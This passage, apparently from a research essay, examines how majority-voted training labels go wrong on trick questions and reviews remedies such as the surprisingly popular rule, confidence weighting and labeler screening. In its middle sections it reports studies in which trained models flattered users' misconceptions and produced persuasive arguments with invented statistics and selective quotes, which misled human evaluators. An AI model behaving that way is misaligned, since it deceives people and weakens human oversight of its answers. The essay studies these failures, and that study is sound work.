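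The same procedure makes a shared error worse. Lowering the temperature to T raises each answer's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table applies this to a model that has learned to answer CRT tasks exactly as Hagendorff and colleagues' participants did, with 38 percent correct, 55 percent intuitive and 7 percent atypical answers (the atypical answers are treated as one answer for simplicity). The last column keeps the 38 percent correct but spreads the other 62 percent evenly over ten wrong answers.

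| Temperature | Correct, errors as people make them | Correct, errors scattered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 2% | almost 100% |

So averaging can't explain why ChatGPT avoided the human error. It might even help explain why davinci-003 did worse than people. Hagendorff and colleagues tested davinci-003 at temperature 0, where a model that had learned a 55 percent tendency toward the intuitive answer would give that answer nearly every time. This explanation is speculative, because davinci-003 learned from ordinary text and not from a record of people's test answers.

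But a third chess model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that these players varied less in their choice of moves, at least in common positions. Presumably, they also tend to make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1,500, but that a player rated 1,500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2,000.

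A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), calls the removal of scattered errors "skill denoising" and distinguishes it from two other ways a model can surpass its sources, "skill selection" and "skill generalization". Selection, in which a model relies on whichever source is good at the task, fits trick questions better than denoising does. A model that answers a bat-and-ball question the way a mathematics teacher would is following a minority rather than taking a vote. But Abreu and colleagues worked with simulated experts, so their study doesn't show that ChatGPT did this.

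### Copying a supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues looked directly at whether a model picks up the errors of a weaker supervisor. Because they wanted to know how people might one day train models more capable than themselves, they let a small model stand in for the people:

1. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
2. They trained a much larger model on those labels.
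3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

The measure of success is how far the student closes the gap in accuracy between its supervisor and the best possible student, a copy trained on correct labels. In one test with photographs, the supervisor was right 56.6 percent of the time, the student 64.2 percent, and the copy 74.9 percent. The student closed (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or about 42 percent, of the gap.

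Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model labeled its data. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones. A student can avoid copying a wrong label if the label conflicts with what the student has already learned and follows no pattern that the student can easily learn.

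To test how much the pattern of errors matters, Burns and colleagues made artificial labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. The student did far better than its labels when the errors were random, but hardly improved on them when the errors came from a simpler model that the student could reproduce exactly. In the most extreme version, every prompt contained the supervisor's answer in a sentence beginning "I think this is". The student then closed 0.2 percent of the gap on average, compared with about 20 percent without the hint.

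The errors people make on trick questions are easy for a model to copy. "Subtract the dollar from the total" is a simpler rule than the correct one, and GPT-3 followed it though nobody set out to teach it. Burns and colleagues also warn that human errors may be easier for future models to copy than a small model's errors were for GPT-4, because models learn so much about how people behave. ChatGPT would very probably have learned to answer 10 cents if OpenAI had trained it on thousands of bat-and-ball tasks with that answer. More likely, trick questions were a tiny part of its training, and most of the rest rewarded correct reasoning.

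Later work has mostly confirmed that the kind of error matters. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove for a simple class of learners that a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the others. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. They also prove that comparing supervisors can't reveal an error that all of them share, as when every labeler writes 10 cents.

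Longer training doesn't help, because it gives the student more time to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw students improve and then get worse during their first pass through the data, and *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) advises against excessive training for theoretical reasons. Students can also lose their advantage over the supervisor on material unlike their training data, where Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues found that they often did worse than their supervisors (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, 2025). *Trust Functions* (2026) says that students still fall short of models trained on correct labels, and that the main difficulty is knowing which weak labels to believe.

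In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the larger model was least able to avoid its supervisor's mistakes when trained on preference data, the kind of data that developers use to train reward models. When it predicted which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, it usually closed only about 10 percent of the gap.

### When people prefer the wrong answer

In Sharma and colleagues' study, explanations lost much of their advantage on the misconceptions that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. For these, the reward model scored the persuasive false reply higher than the explained correction 45 percent of the time. The researchers also showed each pair of replies to five crowd workers, who could not look anything up. The workers usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

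Such preferences affect what a model learns to write. Sharma and colleagues had a model generate 4,096 replies meant to agree with the user's misconception, though a few corrected it, and used the reward model to pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen reply was still sycophantic about 75 percent of the time. A perfect judge would have reduced this to about 25 percent.

The same study includes a test similar to the Moses question. The researchers asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to analyze famous poems, but named the wrong poet in the request. The assistants often repeated the wrong name, although each could name the right poet when asked. People likewise let the mistake about Moses pass despite knowing the relevant fact. Human feedback can't be the only cause of this sycophancy, because Claude 2 already showed sycophancy when its reinforcement learning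 began.

These results describe models from 2023. A newer study suggests that the human preferences behind them favor agreement less strongly than these results imply. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took three collections of human choices between model answers and had a language model grade how much each answer agreed with the user. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

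| Collection | All claims | Correct factual claims | Wrong moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (public voters) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

People preferred agreement only slightly overall, and often when the user was right. Sharma and colleagues had also used HH-RLHF when they found that matching the user's beliefs made an answer more popular, so part of that effect may have been a reasonable preference for confirming true statements. But in Chatbot Arena, people strongly preferred agreement with some claims that deserved correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model rewarded for agreeing with correct users could still learn to agree in general.

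Replacing the human judges with a language model doesn't necessarily help. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an automated judge whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and social harmony. The small model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one whose judge was told to play down those values. The researchers had picked the values because they were likely to have this effect. Values chosen at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

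Training on human ratings can also make wrong answers harder to recognize. In Wen and colleagues' other task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model built for this task and another with a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

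| Reward model | Wrong answers accepted | All judgments that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Built for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| General | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |

The model did not become noticeably more accurate in either case, but its arguments became more persuasive. It invented statistics, quoted selectively and no longer contradicted itself. The evaluators used their full three minutes before and after the training, so they had not stopped trying.

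In the first row, the evaluators' accuracy fell from 57 percent to 41.5 percent. That is below 50 percent, and almost exactly the accuracy of people on CRT tasks once the atypical answers are left out. Training turned the questions into something like trick questions for the evaluators, though they weren't written that way. If the errors were spread evenly over the questions, asking more evaluators would now make the majority less accurate.

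The models in this study had only 7 billion parameters, and people with more time or better tools might have caught more mistakes. The study shows what can happen when a model learns from ratings that are easier to raise by persuading people than by being accurate, but it doesn't measure how often current models mislead people.

### Why arithmetic was the easy case

The best-supported explanation is that the models already had the knowledge to answer correctly and further training made them use it. Davinci-003 improved quickly with a few examples or a warning, and ChatGPT-3.5 was developed from the same model. Worked solutions probably helped, since they let trainers reward correct answers they might not have found themselves, though nobody has tested this on OpenAI's own data. Training on checkable answers explains the progress of later models better than it explains ChatGPT's. Averaging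 human judgments explains none of the improvement, because people share the error and averaging would not remove it.

These advantages are much smaller for questions whose answers nobody can easily check. People who write about the bat-and-ball problem usually know the solution, but people who write about a popular health myth often believe it. A labeler can add two prices in seconds, but a claim about a long document, a medical treatment or a moral dispute may take hours to assess or be impossible to settle. A program has no reference answer to compare such responses with. For general requests of this sort, even DeepSeek returned to reward models trained on preferences.

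Skill at checkable problems may carry over to other questions, but the evidence so far is mixed. DeepSeek R1, for example, did well on paired everyday choices but poorly on questions like the car wash and on impossible plans. A careful person can at least confirm the answers to those questions. If most labelers hold a mistaken belief that they can't test, training a model to give answers they approve of does little to correct it.

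## How can correct labels be obtained on such questions?

When most labelers are wrong, a developer has to find the right answer among the minority's answers or get it from a source other than the vote. Finding it among the minority's answers requires more information about each labeler, and the easiest to collect is how sure the labeler feels.

### Weighting votes by confidence

A developer can ask every labeler for a confidence rating and add up the ratings for each answer instead of counting votes. This overturns a wrong majority only if the people who are right are much more confident than the people who are wrong. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Mata, 2023) compared the two groups' confidence in four studies, using ratings from 1 to 9.

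In the first two studies, 59 and 90 students at Heidelberg answered the three CRT items and a general knowledge quiz. The third study compared CRT items with sums that have no tempting wrong answer, such as finding the price of a piece of fruit when the fruit and a cake cost $8.47 together and the cake costs $6.71. In the fourth, 139 students in Lisbon answered 20 problems, some of them semantic illusions. Each student saw half of the problems in a version where the intuitive answer was correct.

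| Study | Trick question, right answer | Trick question, wrong answer | Comparison question, right answer | Comparison question, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.49 | 6.82 | 7.11 | 4.35 |
| 2 | 7.99 | 6.56 | 6.72 | 4.09 |
| 3 | 8.05 | 6.27 | 7.33 | 5.37 |
| 4 | 6.86 | 6.27 | 7.05 | 4.17 |

*Average confidence on a scale from 1 to 9*

The Heidelberg students were about as sure of their wrong CRT answers as of their right answers to the knowledge questions. A developer who threw out low-confidence labels would therefore remove many errors caused by ignorance but keep most of the 10-cent answers. These ratings also make Mata cautious about the research on conflict detection. People may be less confident when they fall for a trick, but their confidence is still high, which is odd if they know they are wrong.

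Students who solved a CRT item were even more confident. Mata suggests that they had usually thought of the tempting answer and rejected it, so they knew they had seen through a trick. This difference in confidence favors the right answer, but it is small. Suppose 41 percent of labelers are right, as on the average CRT task excluding atypical answers, and everyone's confidence matches the first row of the table. Weighting votes by confidence gives the correct answer 41 × 8.49 = 348 points and the intuitive one 59 × 6.82 = 402. With these ratings, the correct answer wins only if at least 45 percent of labelers are right, and with the ratings from the fourth study, only if at least 48 percent are.

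Weighting answers by confidence can even make labels less accurate. The psychologist Asher Koriat has argued that people feel surest of the answers that most people give, right or wrong, a pattern he calls the consensuality principle. Where this holds, weighting increases the majority's lead, which is useful on ordinary questions but strengthens the wrong answer when most people are wrong.

Mata's fourth study doesn't fit this pattern. The students solved only 32 percent of the trick problems, yet they were slightly more confident when they were right. This may be because someone who works out that the ball costs 5 cents can check the sum and see why others will say 10. Someone who remembers an obscure fact has no such check, and may be less sure of it than other people are of a popular mistake. So weighting answers by confidence probably helps a little on CRT items, though seldom enough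 to overturn the wrong majority, and is riskier on questions of fact.

### The surprisingly popular rule

Drazen Prelec, an economist at MIT, told Scientific American, for its article *Hive Mind*, that confidence ratings leave something out. What a developer would like to know is how sure people are that they have information others lack. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to get at this by asking people about each other. Their surprisingly popular rule works as follows for a question with two answers:

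1. Each person gives an answer.
2. Each person predicts what share of the others will give each answer.
3. The researcher averages the predictions.
4. The answer whose actual share is higher than its predicted share wins, even if it has fewer votes.

Take a CRT item that 41 percent of labelers answer correctly. Those who are right have noticed the trap and expect only 30 percent of people to agree with them. The others see no trap and expect just 10 percent to give the answer that is in fact correct. The average prediction for the correct answer is

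0.41 × 30 + 0.59 × 10 = 18.2 percent

It actually gets 41 percent, far more than predicted, so it wins. The intuitive answer gets 59 percent when people had predicted about 82.

The standard example in Prelec and colleagues' paper is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 90 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 percent say yes even though it isn't. People roughly know these two percentages but don't know which case is real, so they predict that between 60 and 90 percent will say yes. The actual share is 60 percent, which is below the average prediction, so "no" is surprisingly popular, meaning more people choose it than predicted.

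The formal version assumes that everyone shares the same accurate picture of how people would vote if each possible answer were the correct one. It also assumes that each person has one private piece of evidence, independent of everyone else's, and combines it with the shared knowledge by Bayes' rule. Prelec and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions and with a very large number of voters, the rule always picks the answer that the evidence best supports. That answer can still be false if the evidence is misleading.

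They also prove that no method that uses only votes and confidence can do as well. Their proof rests on a pair of imagined questions, one about Philadelphia and one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. For ideal voters, the numbers could be these:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
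| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | no | yes |

The two questions differ only in the predictions. The first three rows are identical, so any formula based on those rows alone must give both questions the same answer and get one of them wrong.

### When the predictions go wrong

CRT items fit this model badly. People who miss the price of the ball have the same information as people who solve it, and there is no possible world in which the ball costs 10 cents. But the rule doesn't need the whole model to be true. Let c be the share of people who are right, a the share that they expect to be right, and b the share that everyone else expects to give that answer. The correct answer wins if c is greater than ca + (1 − c)b, which is the same as

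c(1 − a) > (1 − c)b

The left side grows when people who are right expect others to miss the correct answer, and the right side grows when people who are wrong expect others to give the correct answer. In the example, the left side is 0.41 × 0.70 = 0.287 and the right side is 0.59 × 0.10 = 0.059.

Suppose that the 41 percent who are right find the question so easy that they expect 90 percent to agree, while the others predict 20 percent. The average prediction is 0.41 × 90 + 0.59 × 20 = 48.7 percent. The correct answer gets only 41 percent of the votes, less than predicted, so the rule picks the wrong answer. The rule would pick the correct answer only if the people who are right expected less than about 71 percent agreement. Psychologists call this overestimate the curse of knowledge. In the MIT doctoral thesis *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, McCoy (2018) names it as one way the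 rule can fail.

People may also have no idea what others think. The economist Aurélien Baillon pointed out in the MIT News article *Better wisdom from crowds* that if everyone then guesses an even split, the rule returns the majority answer. But in the example with an average prediction of 18.2 percent, about 72 percent of the labelers would have to replace their predictions with 50 percent before the wrong answer won.

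People could also try to cheat by predicting a low share for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues recommend paying people by the Bayesian truth serum, a formula Prelec published in 2004. It rewards accurate predictions and scores each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. In the same example, an answer of 5 cents would score roughly ln(41 / 18.2) = 0.81 and an answer of 10 cents roughly ln(59 / 81.8) = −0.33. In theory, people maximize their score by being honest.

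### How the rule has done in tests

Prelec and colleagues tried the rule on 490 items and made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote, so where the vote would have made 100 errors, the rule made about 79. The size of the gain depended on the subject:

- Three groups from MIT and Princeton, 116 people in all, judged whether the largest city in each state was its capital. The rule made 48 percent fewer errors than the majority.
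- Thirty-nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered 80 true-or-false trivia questions. Here the rule made 14 percent fewer errors. For most of these questions, the average prediction was close to an even split, which left the rule little to work with.
- Twenty-five dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were malignant. The rule did best, but as Scientific American reports, the difference was not statistically significant.
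- Twenty art professionals and 20 MIT students guessed the prices of 90 artworks. Both groups guessed too low. Shown a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of putting it above $30,000, and a majority of professionals had a 10 percent chance. The rule removed this bias by accepting a "high" verdict with about a quarter of the votes.

On the items with confidence ratings, the rule also made 24.2 percent fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. A developer should expect smaller gains on an ordinary dataset, because the researchers picked many questions that the majority answered wrongly. They used pilot tests to choose the trivia questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half.

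The questions about capitals are also not quite trick questions in the sense used here, because many people who say "Philadelphia" have never learned the right answer, whereas someone who says "10 cents" could probably do the sum.

McCoy came closer with a test on ten CRT-type questions, three of them versions of the originals. In another of the ten, Mary's mother has four children, and the youngest three are called Spring, Summer and Autumn, so the oldest is Mary. Each of 285 American workers on Mechanical Turk saw one question. They first wrote the three answers they thought others would give most often, with a percentage for each, because a list of options would have given the right answer away. Then they gave their own answer and their confidence in it.

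The surprisingly popular rule got all ten questions right. The majority vote and the confidence-weighted vote each got three wrong. Ten questions are too few for this difference to be statistically significant, as McCoy acknowledges, but the predictions help explain it:

| | People who were right | People who were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Listed the correct answer among the three | 82% | 10% |
| Listed the most common wrong answer among the three | 88% | 79% |
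| Thought the correct answer would be the most common | 40% | 0% |

People who missed a question rarely thought anyone would give the correct answer, so b in the formula was close to zero. The rule could therefore tolerate large errors in a. It worked even though two in five of the people who were right overestimated how many others would be right, or at least expected the correct answer to be the most common.

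The majority was right on seven of the ten questions, which is unusual for such items. Some workers may have known the questions already. The order of the tasks may also have helped, since people had to think of other possible answers before giving their own. Mata describes earlier experiments in which people became less sure of a wrong answer after thinking about what others might say. If this explains the result, asking for predictions improves the votes as well as the way of counting them.

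The evidence from other laboratories is encouraging but limited. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* reports that the rule forecast American football results better than all the alternatives tested. The researchers call their results exploratory and in need of replication. Forecasting football also differs from answering trick questions, because nobody knows the answer when people vote.

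The rule takes fairly little of each labeler's time. In the trivia study, workers took 17 seconds on average to give an answer, a confidence rating and a prediction. But the rule needs enough labelers to estimate the shares. Each of McCoy's questions had at least 26 labelers, many more than a developer normally pays for.

### Letting labelers persuade each other

A vote doesn't take into account whether anyone can show that an answer is right. In a discussion, one person who sees that a 10-cent ball and a $1.10 bat cost $1.20 together can explain this to the others. Trouche, Sander and Mercier concluded in 2014 that arguments, more than confidence, explain why groups do well on reasoning problems.

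If one correct member is always enough for a group to reach the right answer, discussion works much better than voting. With 41 percent of people right, a group of three contains at least one of them 79 percent of the time, and a group of five 93 percent of the time. A majority vote in groups of these sizes is right only about a third of the time. Real discussions will fall short of 79 and 93 percent, because the person who is right may keep quiet or explain badly. Some people will also keep their first answer, as almost a quarter of Meyer and Frederick's participants did when the question included the solution.

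Discussion works best when people can check the answer. They can add up two prices, and anyone who hears "it was Noah" will probably remember the story. If group members can't check a claim, they may follow whoever sounds most certain, and the ratings in Mata's studies show how certain people can be when they are wrong. Scientific American mentions research in which communication made crowds less accurate, presumably because people's errors became correlated. A group of five also produces only one label, though the developer pays all five, because people who have discussed a question no longer answer it independently.

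In a cheaper version that requires no meeting, the developer collects answers once, then shows each labeler the two most common ones and asks which is right and why. In one study that Mata cites, people who had answered wrongly became much less confident when they saw the correct answer presented only as a possibility. The developer should not show how many votes each answer received, because labelers in the minority may then simply conform.

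### Asking for the working

A form can also make labelers check their own answer. For the bat-and-ball question, it can have blanks for the price of the ball, the price of the bat, the difference and the total, instead of only the price of the ball. Someone who believes that the ball costs 10 cents will probably enter $1.00 for the bat, which makes the difference 90 cents instead of the required dollar. If the form rejects entries that contradict the question, the labeler has to try again.

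Asking people to explain their answers is a weaker method, since a person can write a confident explanation of a wrong answer. It could still help the correct answer win a vote by spreading the errors across different wrong answers. When davinci-003 had to use algebra on CRT tasks, atypical answers replaced many of its intuitive ones. The correct answer had trailed the intuitive one 5 to 80, and now almost tied with it. People may not respond to the instruction as the model did.

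Asking for full working takes more time. Even when they wrote only the answer, students in Stupple and colleagues' study who got the ball question right took almost twice as long as those who got it wrong. A developer who asks for full working on every item could easily pay several times as much per label, mostly for items that people would have got right anyway.

### Choosing better labelers

A developer can also choose who votes. In *Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets*, Vercammen, Marcoci and Burgman (2021) used the CRT itself to select workers. They gave a four-item version to 95 online workers from Britain and the United States. The pass mark was two correct answers, and only 35 workers passed.

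All the workers also answered nine questions on common errors in reasoning about evidence and chance, along with eight syllogisms. In four of the syllogisms, logic and common sense disagreed. A similar syllogism is "All flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, because the same reasoning would make horses flowers, since they also need water. The workers judged these four syllogisms correctly only 36 percent of the time. Vercammen and colleagues then drew 1,000 random groups of each size, up to 25 workers, and took the most common answer in each group.

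Groups drawn from all 95 workers got worse at these syllogisms as they grew, while groups drawn from the 35 who had passed the screening got better. Condorcet's theorem predicts this decline when most voters are wrong. On the other nine questions, the most common answer among all workers was usually correct because the errors were spread over several options, but screening still helped on eight of them. Passing the screening also predicted performance after the researchers controlled for age, gender, education and scores on a short intelligence test.

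The results for large groups look more impressive than they should, because any 25 people drawn from a pool of 35 include most of the pool. If the pool favors the right answer, nearly every such group will too. The test shows that these 35 workers did better as a group than all 95, but not how often another screened group would be right. Vercammen and colleagues had also planned their study to examine group size, and added the screening analysis as an exploration.

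Screening helps most when it raises each labeler's chance of being right above one half. An increase from 41 to 60 percent would raise the accuracy of a majority vote among 11 labelers from 27 to 75 percent, but an increase from 30 to 45 percent would still leave the majority wrong more than half the time.

The test took 2 minutes and 14 seconds on average. Since 95 people had to take it to yield 35, each accepted worker required about six minutes of testing, which is little time for someone who will label hundreds of items. The greater problem is that the test is well known. Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016) warn in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* that many people in the usual research pools may already know the questions. Scores seem to remain informative among people who have only seen the questions before, but a worker who pastes them into a current language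 model will pass without reflecting. New items or a supervised test would be safer.

### Keys that don't come from a vote

If a developer knows that an item is a trick question, an answer from one careful person who writes out the solution is more reliable than a hundred votes. The written solution matters more than the person's credentials. Of Frederick's MIT students, 52 percent missed at least one of the three CRT items, so an answer key based on an expert's quick answers could repeat the crowd's mistake.

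The dermatology study had a good answer key. Prelec and colleagues used only pictures of lesions that doctors had biopsied, so they could check the dermatologists' opinions against a laboratory result rather than other opinions. For the artworks, they had market prices. The equivalent for a Moses question is the text of Genesis, plus a decision about whether "zero", "can't say" or a correction counts as right.

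A program can check many CRT answers. For the bat and the ball, it takes the proposed price of the ball, x, and tests whether x + (x + 1.00) equals 1.10. For the lily pads, it can start with a patch of any size, double it daily until day 48, and find the day when it was half its final size. Once written, the program takes little compute to run and can mark thousands of variants with different numbers.

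But someone has to translate the question into a formula, and that person can fall for the trick in its wording. A programmer who reads "costs $1.00 more than the ball" as "costs $1.00" will write a test that always accepts 10 cents. A second person should therefore write the test again from the question alone. Semantic illusions are harder to automate, because the program would need to compare every detail in the question with a reliable source, including details that nobody thought to doubt. A painting's sale price can be looked up, but many items, such as which of two essays is better, have no source to check against.

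### Labelers who ask a language model

All of these methods rely on the answers coming from people. But 45 of Hagendorff and colleagues' 500 participants admitted using a language model or other outside help, and others may have done so without admitting it.

Prelec and colleagues had checked for cheating differently in their trivia study. If people were looking up answers, those who took longer should have been right more often, but they weren't. That check is weaker now that a chatbot can answer in a few seconds.

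Help from a language model may well improve the labels on CRT tasks, since even ChatGPT-4 solved nearly all of them. Suppose some labelers copy a model's correct answer and 41 percent of the rest answer correctly on their own. The correct answer then gets a majority if more than about 15 percent of labelers copy. If only 9 percent copy, it gets 46 percent, short of a majority.

Copying a model's answers makes the labels worse when the model is wrong and people are right, as may happen with the car-wash question. If 80 percent of labelers would have said "drive" on their own, but more than 37.5 percent of all labelers copied the model's answer, "walk", the majority label would become "walk". Whether to exclude labelers who use a model therefore depends on the purpose. Hagendorff and colleagues wanted to know how people reason, so they had to exclude them. A developer who only wants the right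 price for the ball might prefer to keep them, but could get the model's answer more cheaply by asking it directly.

In both cases the labels are no longer independent. Suppose that each labeler copies the same model with probability u and otherwise answers alone, and that the model and the people are equally accurate on average. The correlation between any two labelers' successes is then u². The usual formula for correlated observations says that n such labels carry about as much information as

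n / (1 + (n − 1)u²)

independent ones. If 30 percent copy, u² is 0.09, so 11 labels are worth about 6 and 101 labels are worth about 10. However many labelers the developer adds, the total never exceeds 1/0.09, or about 11. The votes give no hint of this, because copied answers look like agreement. Methods that weight labelers by how well they agree with each other can even reward the copying.

### Finding the suspect items

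Most of these remedies cost too much to use on every item, so a developer needs a way to pick out the few that may have a wrong majority label. The pattern of answers sometimes helps identify them. Answers to a trick question tend to fall into two clusters, whereas on an ordinary open question most people agree and the mistakes are scattered. For example, only 5 percent of the Waterloo students gave a price for the ball other than 5 or 10 cents.

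A simple test is to flag every item on which at least two labelers agree on an answer other than the most common one. This takes more labels than developers usually buy. If 41 percent of labelers are right and the rest give the intuitive answer, both answers get at least two votes 59 percent of the time with five labelers and 96 percent of the time with ten. With three labelers, this can't happen. The test also usually fails when very few people are right. If 10 percent know the answer, a panel of ten includes at least two of them only 26 percent of the time.

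Two clusters of answers don't show which answer is correct, or even that one is wrong. A question with two reasonable readings will produce the same pattern, and so will a moral question on which people disagree. On items with only two options, any disagreement looks like two clusters. The developer still has to ask for predictions, let the labelers argue, or work out the answer.

When labelers agree on an item, their votes can't show that the label is wrong, so another check is needed. A strong language model can answer every item and give its reasons, and a reviewer can then look at the items where it disagrees with the majority. In the invented dataset of 1,000 two-option items, 20 of them trick questions, the votes of 11 labelers left 15 wrong labels. If the model is right on 96 percent of the trick items, as ChatGPT-4 was on the CRT tasks, and on 95 percent of the ordinary ones, it will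 disagree with the majority on about 63 items. By checking these, 6 percent of the dataset, the reviewer finds 14 of the 15 wrong labels. A random check of 63 items would find about one.

On the other 49 items, the majority is right and the model is wrong. Replacing all the majority's answers with the model's would produce more errors than keeping them, so the reviewer has to check the model's solution. Checking is easy for a sum, which a program can test, and for a semantic illusion, where the model should name the false detail so the reviewer can look it up.

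The method also depends on the model not sharing the human error. Davinci-003 gave the intuitive answer to most CRT tasks, so it would have agreed with the labelers on all but about one of the 15 wrong labels. A current model is much better at CRT tasks, but it may mistake a plain question that looks like a riddle for a trick question. Before relying on a model, the developer can test it on a few dozen items with known answers, half of them trick questions and half the same questions with the trick removed.
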